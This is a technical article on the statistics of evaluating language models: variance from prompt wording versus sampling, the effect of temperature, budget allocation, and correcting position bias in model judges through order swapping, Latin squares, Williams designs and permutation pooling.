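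In Nguyen and Ahmad's survey data, the small open-weight model Yi-6B varied more across repeats than across prompts on all ten questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answer each time a prompt was repeated, but it ran under deterministic settings, so this doesn't show that it has no sampling noise. Its answer on how justifiable homosexuality is differed from its answer to the reference prompt under 25 of the other 29 prompts. For 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, the standard deviations from repeats and from prompts added up to more than the spread between the models' average answers. This count is pessimistic because it adds standard deviations instead of variances, but it's still a good reason to distrust a fine-grained ranking of models by their cultural values.

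### Why can a lower temperature increase dependence on the prompt?

Researchers often set the temperature to zero to get stable answers. This reduces sampling noise but can increase the version variance. Feng and colleagues explain the effect with two versions that favour opposite answers by the same margin.

Suppose that at a temperature of 1, the model picks A with probability 0.60 under one version of a prompt and 0.40 under the other. The version variance is then 0.01 and the sampling variance is 0.24. At a temperature of 0.2, the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12, so the version variance rises to about 0.145 and the sampling variance falls to about 0.105. As the temperature approaches zero, the first version yields only A and the second only B, so the whole 0.25 is version variance. Lowering the temperature doesn't change the model's underlying scores, but it turns a slight preference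 into a fixed answer, much as a majority vote over many replies does.

If both versions of a question favour A, say with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.60, lowering the temperature moves both probabilities towards 1 and the variance between versions shrinks towards zero. Whether this variance rises or falls in practice depends on how many questions have versions that favour different answers.

Feng and colleagues measured disagreement from wording (the prompt component) and from chance (the call component) in two judges, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B. They used 40 items, 48 prompts, both answer orders and four calls for each combination. Their measure of disagreement equals twice the variance for a two-way verdict. When they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, Qwen's call component fell from 0.354 to 0.006, while its prompt component rose from 0.011 to 0.054. Gemma's prompt component rose less,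 by 0.014. Both increases reappeared on 320 new items with 24 new prompts.

Simpler measures do not show the rise in prompt dependence. Without the correction for few repeats, Qwen's prompt component was 0.0546 at both temperatures, because the fall in noise offset that rise. Single replies to different prompts agreed more often, with the rate rising from 0.57 to 0.71. Total disagreement did fall, but a larger share of what remained came from the prompt. At a temperature of zero, the researchers would have learned almost nothing from further repeats of one prompt.

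Written reasoning can raise the call component. With a 1,024-token thinking budget, Gemma 4's call component rose from 0.013 to 0.093 on a set of 32 items. A developer who turns reasoning on may therefore need more replies to get a stable average, even if the individual replies are better.

### Dividing a fixed number of calls

Suppose a developer can afford a certain number of calls per question. They choose K versions at random, ask each one M times and average all the replies. Each version's average has variance τ² + σ²/M, and averaging over K versions divides this by K, which gives the last two terms of the earlier error formula:

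variance = τ²/K + σ²/(KM)

Take a version variance of 0.04, a sampling variance of 0.16 and 20 calls.

| Versions (K) | Repeats of each (M) | Version part | Sampling part | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.040 | 0.008 | 0.048 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.010 |

The sampling part is the same in every row because it depends only on the total number of calls. Using more versions reduces the version part without adding sampling noise, so if a new version costs no more than a repeat, it is always best to ask each version once. In this example, asking five versions once each gives a variance of 0.04, which is as low as one version could reach with unlimited repeats.

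*Escaping the Mode Lottery* (2026) derives a variance with the same two terms for training a model on several responses to each prompt. Its prompts are different training examples rather than versions of one question, but adding responses per prompt still cannot reduce the variance below the prompt term.

New versions aren't always cheap, however. Somebody may have to write each one and check that it still asks the same question. Let this cost as much as c replies, on top of the replies themselves. A budget worth C replies then pays for K = C/(c + M) versions, and the variance becomes

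(τ² + σ²/M)(c + M) / C

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on M, namely τ²M and cσ²/M. One grows with M and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when

M = √(cσ²/τ²)

If a new version costs as much as nine replies, the variances above give M = √(9 × 4) = 6 replies per version. A budget worth 60 replies then buys four versions with six replies each, for a variance of about 0.017. For the same budget, six versions with one reply each would have a variance of 0.033, and one version with 51 replies would have a variance of 0.043. If the formula gives a value below 1, each version should get a single reply. This will often happen when a developer reuses the same instructions for hundreds of questions, because writing them then costs very little per question.

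The developer still needs some repeats to estimate τ² and σ², because single replies mix the two. Messing recommends a small crossed pilot, followed by a larger run designed around its results. In his MMLU simulations, the pilot-based design used the budget for new questions first, then for new prompts once the pool of 200 questions ran out. At larger budgets, this design had roughly half the error of asking every question once with one prompt. Asking each question three times with one prompt produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the pilot-based design.

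Repeats also did little for the safety ratings. Compared with one prompt and one judge, three prompts and three judges without repeats cut the projected standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would have cost 120 times as much as one prompt and one judge, and reduced the error by only a further 5%. Most of the gain probably came from the extra judges, given how much they disagreed.

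Repeating one prompt can also make a model look less capable and more reliable on a benchmark than varying the wording does. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* compares five attempts at a question, each worded differently, with five attempts in one wording. Varying the wording raised a measure of whether the model can reach the right answer by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points, and lowered a measure of whether it does so reliably by 0.5 to 11.3 points.

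### What the formula assumes

The formula treats the K versions as independent draws from a defined population, such as all the ways customers might phrase a request. Without such a population, τ² has no definite value. If a system always averages over the same versions, an error estimate that allows for new versions will be too large. Messing's intervals are too wide for this reason when the target is a fixed set of prompts and judges.

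Near-duplicate prompts also break the assumption of independence. Nguyen and Ahmad's 30 prompts combine three tones with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average person" and "a typical person". On a two-dimensional map of cultural values, changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B's answers by up to 2.4 units, comparable to the distance between countries. When tone matters more than the description, 30 such prompts may provide little more information than three.

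The versions must also measure the same thing. Messing wrote a fifth MMLU prompt that omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the replies were cut off before they reached an answer. He excluded the prompt because it changed the answer format. If he had kept it and marked the unfinished replies wrong, prompts would have accounted for 70% of the variance instead of 2.7%. Excluding it makes sense if the aim is to measure knowledge, because a truncated reply doesn't show what the model knows. But if a product's users often forget to specify a format, its developer needs to measure those failures too.

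Even a small rewording can fail this test. Nguyen and Ahmad at first asked about "the role of God", partly because one model had refused to answer the survey's original question about how important God is in the respondent's life. With their rewording, the median ratio of noise to differences between models was 1.45, the worst of the ten questions. The ratio fell to 0.95 when they restored the original question. Versions that change the surrounding task are riskier still. The formula also leaves out shared bias, so the average can be inaccurate even when the variance is small.

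## How does swapping the order of two options correct a model judge?

Developers use model judges to rank models and label training data, so a judge that favours one position can distort both. Order swapping corrects for this by showing the judge each pair twice, once in each order, and combining the two verdicts.

### From two verdicts to one

Suppose the answers are X and Y. One prompt shows X as answer A and Y as answer B, and the other reverses them. The developer then converts each reply from a label to the answer it refers to, because "A" means X in one prompt and Y in the other. Without this step, a judge that always replied "A" would look consistent, and one that always chose X would look inconsistent.

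| Reply with X first | Reply with Y first | Verdicts after translation | Average score for X | Strict tie rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | X, X | 1 | X wins |
| B | A | Y, Y | 0 | Y wins |
| A | A | X, Y | 0.5 | Tie |
| B | B | Y, X | 0.5 | Tie |
| A | Tie | X, tie | 0.75 | Tie |

Developers disagree about split verdicts, where the judge picks a different answer in each order. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) counts a split as a tie and warns that discarding splits leaves little data when position bias is common. Discarding them also changes the result. If a model wins 40 of 100 comparisons in both orders, loses 20 and splits 40, its win rate is 60% when splits count as ties, worth half a win each, and 67% when the developer discards them.

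Another choice is whether to let the judge declare a tie itself. *BayesJudge* proves that forced choices can't reveal how often a judge considers two answers equal. A judge that picks X 60% of the time when forced to choose might never consider the answers equal, or it might consider them equal 50% of the time, prefer X 30% of the time and prefer the other answer 20% of the time. A prompt that allows ties can distinguish between these cases.

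### The algebra of a swap

The log-odds of choosing X are log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the judge picks X. They are zero when the judge is evenly divided and positive when it favours X. Suppose they equal

ℓ₁ = d + b when X comes first, and ℓ₂ = d − b when X comes second.

Here d is the judge's preference between the answers, and b is the pull of the first position, which is negative for a judge that favours the second. *BayesJudge* uses this model with different symbols, and so do Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, a method for correcting and combining the verdicts of many judges. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

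d = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂) / 2 and b = (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂) / 2.

So averaging the log-odds removes the position bias completely if the bias has the same strength in both orders. A developer who uses only one order can measure d + b but can't separate d from b.

Many developers see only verdicts, not probabilities, so they average the verdicts. With enough replies, this amounts to averaging the probabilities. If d = 0.5 and b = 1, the judge picks X 82% of the time when X comes first and 38% when it comes second. The average is 59.8%, but without position bias the judge would pick X 62.2% of the time.

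The average still identifies the right favourite, because it exceeds one half exactly when d is positive. But it understates the preference whenever d and b are both non-zero. Probabilities can't rise above 1, so the favourable position adds less to X's chances (20 points here) than the unfavourable one takes away (24 points). If b were 4.7, the same preference (d = 0.5) would produce an average of only 50.5%, which few developers could distinguish from a tie.

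Suppose the judge is deterministic, as it nearly is at a temperature of zero. It picks X whenever the log-odds are positive, so X wins in both orders only if d is greater than |b|, and Y wins in both only if d is less than −|b|. For values of d in between, the verdicts split and the result is a tie. A judge with d = 0.5 and b = 1 will split its verdicts, while one with the same d but b = 0.25 will choose X both times. The number of ties therefore depends on the judge as well as on the answers.

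If the judge's verdicts vary from reply to reply, discarding the splits has the opposite effect to averaging. The odds that both verdicts favour X rather than both favouring Y are

e^(d + b) · e^(d − b) = e^(2d).

Counting only the cases where the judge chooses the same option in both orders cancels the position bias but doubles the log-odds. With an unbiased log-odds of d = 0.5 for X and a position bias of b = 1, the judge chooses X in both orders 31% of the time, Y in both 11% of the time, and different options in the two orders the rest of the time. X's share of the agreements is 73%, compared with 62.2% for an unbiased judge. Someone with many replies about the same pair could recover d exactly by halving the log-odds of the agreements.

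### Is one random order enough?

Choosing the order at random once for each pair takes less compute than judging both orders. RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known winners, does this in its standard setup. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) instead ran each pair in both orders in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*.

Over many pairs, a random order gives neither model an advantage, but each verdict still contains the bias. If the judge is deterministic and |d| is less than |b|, the random order alone decides the winner. This may not matter for a leaderboard, but it does if someone uses the individual verdicts to train another model.

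For an average win rate, the better design depends on how much the pairs differ. Suppose a developer can afford 2N calls and has plenty of pairs. Let V be the variance between pairs in the probability that X wins, averaged over the two orders. Let O be the variance between the two orders of one pair, and W the sampling variance. The variance of the estimated win rate is

(V + O + W) / 2N for one random order on each of 2N pairs, and

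(2V + W) / 2N for both orders on each of N pairs.

Judging each pair in one random order is better if V is larger than O, which means that new pairs are more informative than new orders. If there are no more pairs to judge, swapping is better. For the earlier judge, which picks X with probability 0.9 when X comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the average of two replies has a variance of 0.114 if each order is chosen independently at random, compared with 0.083 if each order is used once.

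Unlike either design, a fixed order leaves all of b in the result. This happens, for example, when a developer always puts the new model's answer before the old model's.

### How strong is position bias?

Shi and colleagues ran 15 judges, most of them from 2023 and 2024, on two sets of tasks, for a total of over 150,000 evaluations. MT-Bench contains questions for chat assistants, and DevBench covers software development. They used three measures:

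- *Repetition stability* is the share of repeated replies to one prompt that give the most common verdict, averaged over prompts.
- *Position consistency* is the share of comparisons in which the same answer wins in both orders.
- *Preference fairness* runs from −1, for a judge that always picks the first answer, to 1, for a judge that always picks the second.

The published formula for preference fairness multiplies counts by rates. For two answers, it simplifies to the share of comparisons that split towards the second position minus the share that split towards the first.

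Shi and colleagues conclude from high repetition stability that the position bias of capable judges is not just random variation. But stability scores are less impressive than they look, because the study used three repeats, and a coin tossed three times would score 0.75 on average. With two options, a stability of R means that two replies to the same prompt disagree with probability 2(1 − R), which can be compared directly with the rate of disagreement after a swap. The table includes this conversion for some of the MT-Bench results.

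| Judge | Repeats that disagree | Verdicts that change after a swap | Net tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0% | 24% | 12 points towards the first |
| GPT-4 | 6% | 18% | 2 points towards the second |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 18% | 1 point towards the second |
| o1-mini | 20% | 24% | 4 points towards the first |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 22% | 43% | 18 points towards the second |

Chance explains almost none of GPT-4o's inconsistency but could explain most of o1-mini's, although Shi and colleagues repeated only a sample of the questions. A developer using o1-mini might gain as much from collecting extra replies as from swapping the order.

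The bias also changes with the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no net preference for either position on MT-Bench but favoured the second answer by 22 points on DevBench. When the answers were swapped, Claude 3 Haiku changed its verdict in 77% of DevBench comparisons, nearly always by picking whichever answer came second. Prompt length had little effect.

Judges were more consistent when one model's answers were clearly better than the other's, as the model with d and b predicts, because a large d outweighs the bias. But Shi and colleagues' evidence for this is partly circular. They measure the quality gap by how far a model's win rate is from 50%, and they count splits as ties in that rate. With two options, the gap therefore can't exceed half the position consistency. If a judge picks the same answer in both orders in 60% of comparisons, the gap can be at most 30 points, however different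 the answers are. Some of the relationship would therefore appear even if quality had no effect on consistency.

In a benchmark that @LechMazur (2026) launched in April, judges compare two lightly edited versions of one story in both orders, so the gap in quality is deliberately small. The median model changed its choice in 45% of decisive comparisons, and GPT-5.4, the worst, did so in 66%. The median is hard to interpret, since a judge that picked at random would change its choice half the time. GPT-5.4's rate can't come from random choice alone, because two independent replies disagree more than half the time only if the judge tends to favour different stories in the two orders. The same judges would presumably change their choices less often on answers of very different quality.

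### Estimating the order effect instead of discarding it

Split verdicts can be used to estimate b. In the model with d and b, the odds that both verdicts favour the first position rather than both favouring the second are e^(2b), whatever the value of d. Half the natural logarithm of the ratio of first-position splits to second-position splits therefore estimates b.

*BayesJudge* instead estimates b by updating a probability distribution over each judge's bias as comparisons arrive. It also reports counts of splits for three judges on SummEval, a set of human-rated summaries, so the simple ratio can serve as a check on its estimates.

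| Judge | Splits towards first / second position | b from the ratio | b from *BayesJudge* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 / 68 | −0.29 | −0.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 / 273 | −1.16 | −1.14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 / 794 | −3.3 | −4.7 |

The methods agree closely for GPT-4o-mini. Claude's figure is very uncertain because the ratio depends on a single split towards the first position, but Claude's bias is clearly by far the largest. Given two equally good summaries and ignoring ties, a judge with b = −1.14 would pick the second 76% of the time, and one with b = −4.7 would pick it 99% of the time. All three judges ran at temperature zero, so these percentages describe verdicts across many comparisons, not how often repeating a prompt would change the reply.

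*BayesJudge* suggests that combining judges with different biases cancels their position effects. That can't be the explanation for these three judges, since all of them favour the second position. Swapping the order cancels their bias, whereas averaging their verdicts in one order would leave a strong bias towards whichever summary came second.

Including the bias in the model slightly improves predictions on SummEval. Setting b to zero lowered the log-likelihood of held-out verdicts from the raters and judges from −9.78 to −9.90, a fall of about 12% in the average probability the model assigned to those verdicts. The loss was larger on artificial data, but the researchers had generated those data with strong position bias in one of the two judges.

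Cai and colleagues go further and estimate a separate b for each of 21 judges while ranking the models that wrote the answers. Let s be a model's score in the eyes of one judge. When model i appears before model j, the log-odds that the judge prefers i's answer are

sᵢ − sⱼ + b,

and when i appears after j, they are sᵢ − sⱼ − b. The method finds the scores and biases that best fit all the verdicts together, and then reads the ranking from the scores.

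We can estimate a judge's position bias even if no pair appears in both orders. Suppose a judge sees P before Q, Q before R, and R before P. The log-odds in favour of the first model are s_P − s_Q + b, s_Q − s_R + b and s_R − s_P + b, where s is a model's score and b is the bias towards the first position. When we add them, the scores cancel and leave 3b. The method fails if one group of models always comes first and is only compared with a group that always comes second, because a better first group would look the same as a bias towards the first position.

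Cai and colleagues avoid fitting their scores to averaged probabilities because the resulting log-odds gaps aren't additive. Suppose the order bias b is 2 and, without it, P beats Q by 1 and Q beats R by 1, all in log-odds. Averaging the probabilities over the two orders shrinks each gap to 0.45, so P should beat R by 0.90. But the averaged probability for P against R gives a gap of 1.05, so no single set of scores fits all three comparisons.

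The researchers tested the correction on five judges that were sensitive to order, showing only 5% of the comparisons in the reversed order. They then checked how well the scores predicted human choices on three benchmarks. A method that ignored order became much worse at this, and worse still when the researchers added eight artificial judges that chose by position alone. The corrected method remained stable. It was designed for this situation, so a developer who can already run every comparison in both orders should expect a smaller benefit.

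The correction also assumes that b is constant for each judge, which is doubtful given how much Claude 3.5 Sonnet's bias varied between MT-Bench and DevBench. Asking in both orders is safer here because each comparison supplies its own correction. Cai and colleagues also score models rather than individual answers, so their scores can be used to rank two chatbots but not to determine which of two particular replies is better.

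### Does reasoning make judges less sensitive to order?

Jayarao and colleagues tested Qwen 3 4B, a small model, on 1,000 samples from RewardBench. With reasoning, the model gave the same verdict in both orders 91.3% of the time on average, up from 83.4% without reasoning. The gains varied greatly by category.

| Category | Consistent without reasoning | Consistent with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.3% | 95.3% |
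| Difficult chat | 72.8% | 80.0% |
| Safety | 88.9% | 93.4% |
| Reasoning tasks | 76.4% | 96.4% |

The largest gain came on reasoning tasks, where the judge's accuracy also rose from 77% to 96%. This suggests reasoning may have increased d instead of reducing b. A judge that has worked out which solution is correct has a strong preference, so the same position bias changes fewer verdicts. If so, the bias would still affect comparisons with no checkable answer.

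However, NeuronFeed, an AI news site, describes a study of 13 reasoning setups on multiple-choice questions in which position bias increased with the length of the reasoning in 12 setups. The correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.41 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 had a bias score of 0.019 overall, but 0.071 in the quarter of cases with the longest reasoning.

Harder questions probably produce longer reasoning, and a model that is unsure of the answer is more easily swayed by its position bias. That could account for much of the correlation, and controlling for accuracy only partly removes the problem. The study's truncation experiment, in which researchers cut a chain of reasoning at different points and let the model continue from there, is better evidence. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the share of continuations that moved to the option favoured by position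 rose from 16% at early cuts to 32% at late ones. NeuronFeed doesn't name the paper, so the figures are difficult to check, and answering an exam question is a different task from judging two essays.

The two findings are compatible because Jayarao and colleagues compare the same model with and without reasoning, whereas the other study compares short and long reasoning. A judge could benefit from some reasoning and still be most biased when it reasons longest. In Shi and colleagues' results, o1-mini, a reasoning model, was no more consistent on MT-Bench than GPT-4o, which gives little reason to expect reasoning in general to help. Developers who use a reasoning judge should still ask it to compare the options in both orders.

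### What a swap leaves in place

Suppose the judge also has a bias c towards some feature of answer X, such as its length. The log-odds are d + c + b when X comes first and d + c − b when it comes second, so their average is d + c. The swap removes b because b changes sign, but it can't remove c, which is the same in both orders and is therefore a shared bias in the earlier terms.

Swapping the order also doesn't correct a judge's preference for a particular style or for its own writing. A judge that favours text resembling its own will favour it in both positions, so its verdicts will look consistent. Likewise, a judge that always chose the longer answer would have perfect position consistency.

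Jayarao and colleagues tested the effect of length by having another model pad the worse answer in each pair. Without reasoning, the judge's consistency score on difficult chat questions was 59.5% with padding, compared with 72.8% when the order was swapped instead. Reasoning raised the padding score to 71.9%. Inserted claims, such as that 90% of people preferred one of the answers, also affected the verdicts, but less than padding did.

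A statistical model can include length just as it includes order, and *BayesJudge* outlines such an extension. But while the order of the answers should never affect a verdict, a longer answer may really be better, so the judge's verdicts alone can't show how much of its preference for length is a mistake. Cai and colleagues therefore treat position bias and disagreement with people as separate problems. They estimate the position bias first, then use a limited number of human comparisons to adjust the ranking.

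Source framing, or how a prompt describes where a text came from, can matter more than order. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) gave a small version of Google's Gemma 4 two short documents that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and asked which to use. Fitch presented one document as an official guideline and the other as a recent team update, and varied both their order and which word each recommended. Let t be the model's general preference for the word "Waterfall", f the advantage a word gets from being recommended in the team update, and q the advantage it gets from coming second.

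| First document | Second document | Log-odds of "Waterfall" |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline: Agile | Update: Waterfall | t + f + q |
| Update: Waterfall | Guideline: Agile | t + f − q |
| Guideline: Waterfall | Update: Agile | t − f − q |
| Update: Agile | Guideline: Waterfall | t − f + q |

If we swap only the order, we average the first two rows, which removes q but leaves t and f mixed together. Fitch needed all four rows to separate them. In a pilot without this balancing, the model's preferences for particular words created a spurious difference of 1.58 in log-odds.

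In the condition Fitch regards as cleanest, the framing effect f was 1.054 and the position effect q was −0.265, so framing outweighed position by about four to one. The ratio shouldn't be generalised, because it comes from 13 pairs of project-management words and one model, which was choosing between conflicting documents, not judging answers. When the documents repeated a short phrase before each recommended word, the framing effect fell by about half and the ratio fell to roughly 2.5. Across ten prompt designs, the preference for the first document ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 in log-odds, which is further evidence against treating position bias as a fixed property of a model.

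Averaging over all four rows would also cancel the framing effect, leaving only a measure of whether the model favors the word "Waterfall". If the team update really does replace an old guideline, that is a good reason to follow it, and balancing the labels would remove the information that should decide the answer.

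## How is order balanced when there are many options?

With two options, asking the question in both orders covers every possible order. Four options have 24 orders, and the position of the correct answer can greatly affect a model's score. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, moved the correct answer to the same position in every MMLU question. Llama-30B, an early open-weight model, scored 68.2% when the correct answer was always option A and 41.2% when it was always option D.

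### Pooling over every order

Suppose a system asks a question in every possible order of its n options, translates each label back to the option it stood for, and averages the probabilities. Let f(π) be the model's probabilities for the options when it receives them in order π. The pooled answer is

F = (1 / n!) · Σ f(π), summed over all n! orders π.

If the user lists the options in a different order, the system rearranges the new list in all n! ways. Exactly one rearrangement turns the new list into any given order, so the system sends the same n! prompts as before, in a different sequence. The sum doesn't depend on that sequence, so F stays the same.

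The proof holds for any model, however large its position bias, and even if that bias changes with the question or the neighbouring options. But the system has to weight the orders by a rule that doesn't depend on the user's list, and it can't break ties in favour of whichever option the user put first. If it samples replies instead of using the model's probabilities directly, two runs can still differ because of sampling noise. The proof doesn't extend to rewordings, since nobody can list every rewording of a question.

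The drawback is cost. Five options need 120 prompts, and ten need 3,628,800.

A system can use less compute by drawing a few orders at random. The expected answer still doesn't depend on the order in which the user typed the options, but the answer in any one run depends on which orders are drawn. By the earlier error formula, averaging over four random orders only halves the standard deviation that comes from order. With four options, a given option also has a 32% chance of never coming first in those four orders.

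Another method is to sort the options alphabetically before asking. This needs only one prompt and makes the answer exactly invariant to the user's order, but the option that comes first alphabetically always gets the full benefit of the first position. Averaging over every order avoids this because each option appears in each position equally often.

### Rotations and Latin squares

Four of the 24 possible orders are enough to put each of four options in every position equally often. These orders can come from a Latin square, a grid in which every symbol appears once in each row and once in each column. Each row is a prompt, and each column is a position. The simplest Latin square moves the first option to the end in each new row, which gives the rotations in the table.

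| Prompt | Rotations | Williams design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | W X Y Z | W X Z Y |
| 2 | X Y Z W | X Y W Z |
| 3 | Y Z W X | Y Z X W |
| 4 | Z W X Y | Z W Y X |

Rotating four options, W, X, Y and Z, keeps most neighbours together. X comes directly after W in three of the four rotations, and W never comes directly after X. Suppose Z is obviously wrong and makes the next option look good. The model picks the option after Z half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. When Z is last, it picks each of the others a third of the time. W follows Z in three of the rotations, so the model picks it 46% of the time on average, compared with 27% each for X and Y, even though it has no preference among the three.

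Aggregating over rotations also doesn't make the answer exactly invariant to the original order. The 24 orders of four options form six groups of four, and rotating an order never takes it out of its group. If the user swaps two options, the system uses a different group and may give a different answer. Sorting the options before rotating them fixes this and still takes only four prompts.

### Balancing which option follows which

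In a Williams design, named after the statistician who published it in 1949, every option also directly follows every other option equally often. In the example above, W, X and Y each directly follow Z once, so each averages exactly one third.

The first prompt lists the first two options, then the rest alternately from the back and front of the original list, so W, X, Y, Z becomes W, X, Z, Y. Each later prompt replaces every option in the previous prompt with the next one in the original list, going from Z back to W. The steps between neighbours in the first prompt are all different, so across the prompts no option directly follows the same option twice. W to X is one place forward, X to Z is two, and Z to Y is three (counting round the end). In a rotation, every step is one place forward, so the same pairs keep recurring. The third prompt is also the reverse of the first, and the fourth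 is the reverse of the second, so each option comes before each other option in exactly half the prompts.

An even number of options needs one such square, and an odd number needs two. *The Design of Order-of-Addition Experiments* (2017) adds that if the number of options n is a prime or a power of a prime, n(n − 1) orders can also balance what came two or more places earlier. For five options, that means using 20 orders instead of all 120 possible orders.

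A Williams design can balance ten options with only ten orders. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) used one to balance the order of ten therapeutic frameworks within each of 15 written cases, and repeated each order three times. In *CCD-Bench*, Rahman and Salam (2026) instead balanced the orders across questions. They gave models 2,182 dilemmas, each with ten answers that reflected different cultures, and used a separate square for each of seven subject areas. This protects each culture's overall share of choices from order effects, but the answer to any one dilemma still depends on the order in which its options appeared.

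Rahman and Salam report negligible order effects, but their threshold for "negligible" is fairly generous. The effect would still have qualified if models had chosen five of the ten positions almost 13% of the time each and the other five just over 7% each.

### Are balanced orders better than random ones?

In some tasks, a model's judgment of an option depends on the option before it. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had three models accept or reject 30 research proposals. Each model read all 30 in one prompt and rated them in sequence, and this was repeated with 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that came directly after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came directly after an acceptance. The other two models showed the same tendency. Under rotation, the proposal listed after the best one would follow it in almost every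 prompt, and would probably be accepted less often as a result.

Li and Ding then used simulations based on two of the judges to compare how often Williams designs and random orders found the best of six items. With the simulated Claude Haiku 4.5, which treated the first item very differently from the rest, the Williams design found the best item more often than random orders did, by 1.2 percentage points with six orders, 2.0 with twelve and 3.1 with eighteen. It gave no benefit with the simulated Gemini, whose ratings varied little with position. It also made little difference when Li and Ding fitted a statistical model with terms for the first position and the previous verdict, since the model already corrected for both. The results may not carry over to a judge that reads several options and picks one, because the judge in this task reacts to its own earlier verdicts.

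In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found order effects even when a judge scores a single text. The prompt often includes a rubric that describes what each score from 1 to 5 means, so the judge is in effect answering a multiple-choice question. They tested six open-weight judges with ten orders of the rubric, five rotations of 1-2-3-4-5 and five of 5-4-3-2-1, so that every score appeared twice in each position. A judge with no position bias would choose each position 20% of the time. On SummEval, the set of human-rated summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias, choosing the first position 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%.

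Xu and colleagues compared these ten balanced orders with ten random orders and with ten repeats of the usual order. They measured how well the average scores correlated with human ratings, for six judges on two datasets.

| Ten judgments per text | Result across the 12 combinations |
|---|---|
| Balanced orders compared with one fixed order | Significantly better in 8, significantly worse in none |
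| Balanced orders compared with random orders | No significant difference in 10, slightly better in 2 |

With ten orders, variety matters much more than exact balance. Three balanced orders gave 70% of the improvement that ten gave, and five gave 87%. Ten repeats of the fixed order gave only 8%, which is unsurprising at a temperature of zero. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes an older comparison in which GPT-4 agreed with people 60.9% of the time with six replies in one order and 62.5% with six replies spread across different orders.

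The balanced rubric also kept the same score descriptions side by side. For example, the description of score 3 was always next to those of 2 and 4 unless it came first or last. A Williams design, which balances neighbours, would also have needed ten orders for five scores, so Xu and colleagues could have balanced the neighbours without using more orders. But random orders break up these neighbours and did no better, so neighbours probably mattered little here.

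When Xu and colleagues used the scores to rank four responses to the same prompt, the top response differed between the balanced and fixed orders for 15–41% of prompts. Some of these differences may come from ties rather than position bias. A judge at temperature zero gives nearly the same whole-number score every time it sees the fixed order, so responses will often tie for first place, and averaging over ten orders breaks the ties. This might also be why GPT-OSS-120B, which had the least position bias, still changed its top response for 21–38% of prompts.

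Balancing the scores doesn't balance other parts of the prompt, including the order of the criteria. When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria, such as coherence and fluency, their order significantly affected the scores in 58 of 60 tests. At most, moving a criterion changed its average score by 0.80 points on the five-point scale.

### Ranked lists

If the model has to rank the items, the system must combine whole rankings. *Found in the Middle* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method called permutation self-consistency. The system repeatedly shuffles the list and asks the model to rank it, usually 20 times. It then finds the Kemeny ranking, which is the one with the smallest total distance to the model's rankings. The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they put in opposite orders.

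Suppose three shuffles produce the rankings X Y Z, X Z Y and Z X Y. X ranks above Y in all three, X ranks above Z in two, and Z ranks above Y in two. The Kemeny ranking is therefore X Z Y, which disagrees with each of the other two rankings on one pair. Finding it for a long list can take a lot of computation, but fast methods exist.

Tang and colleagues tested the method on three sorting tasks with seven models, and it improved results in all 21 combinations. When GPT-4 sorted arithmetic expressions by value, the correlation with the correct order rose from 0.835 to 0.896. For the smallest Llama 2 model, it rose from 0.087 to 0.242. The method also improved results in 13 of 16 tests in which models ranked search results by relevance. GPT-4 gained 5% on average, while RankVicuna, which had already been trained on shuffled lists, gained only 0.4%. Five shuffles gave about two thirds of the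 benefit of twenty, much as in the rubric study. Raising the temperature to get more varied rankings didn't help.

The paper also proves that the pooled ranking converges to the true one, but only if each ranking gets some randomly chosen items in the right order and places the rest at random. A shared bias, such as a preference for long passages, breaks this assumption and remains in the pooled ranking.

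*Sift or Get Off the PoC* (2025), which introduces a newer ranking method called SiftRank, points out that the whole list has to fit into one prompt. To rank 100 search results, Tang and colleagues gave the model a small window at a time, working from the bottom of the list to the top, and shuffled the results only within each window. A result's starting place in the full list therefore still affects which others it is compared with. In *One Pass, Any Order*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) avoid shuffling by using a model whose design makes its scores independent of list order.

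### Is it the letter or the position?

Rotating the options balances letters and positions together. That is enough for a developer who only wants to cancel the bias, but a researcher looking for its cause must also change which letter stands in which position:

| Prompt | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A. W | B. X | C. Y | D. Z |
| 2 | C. X | D. W | A. Z | B. Y |
| 3 | D. Y | C. Z | B. W | A. X |
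| 4 | B. Z | A. Y | D. X | C. W |

Each option gets each letter once and each position once, and each letter appears once in each position. This lets the researcher measure label bias and position bias separately.

Zheng and colleagues separated the effect of the option letters from the effect of position by measuring how much a model's accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points. It was still 5.1 when they shuffled the letters, so that A could label an option in any position, but fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters. They concluded that the letters caused most of the bias. However, the results varied across the 20 models they tested. Llama-30B still had a strong position bias without letters, and for two Llama 2 models, removing the letters slightly increased the imbalance on MMLU.

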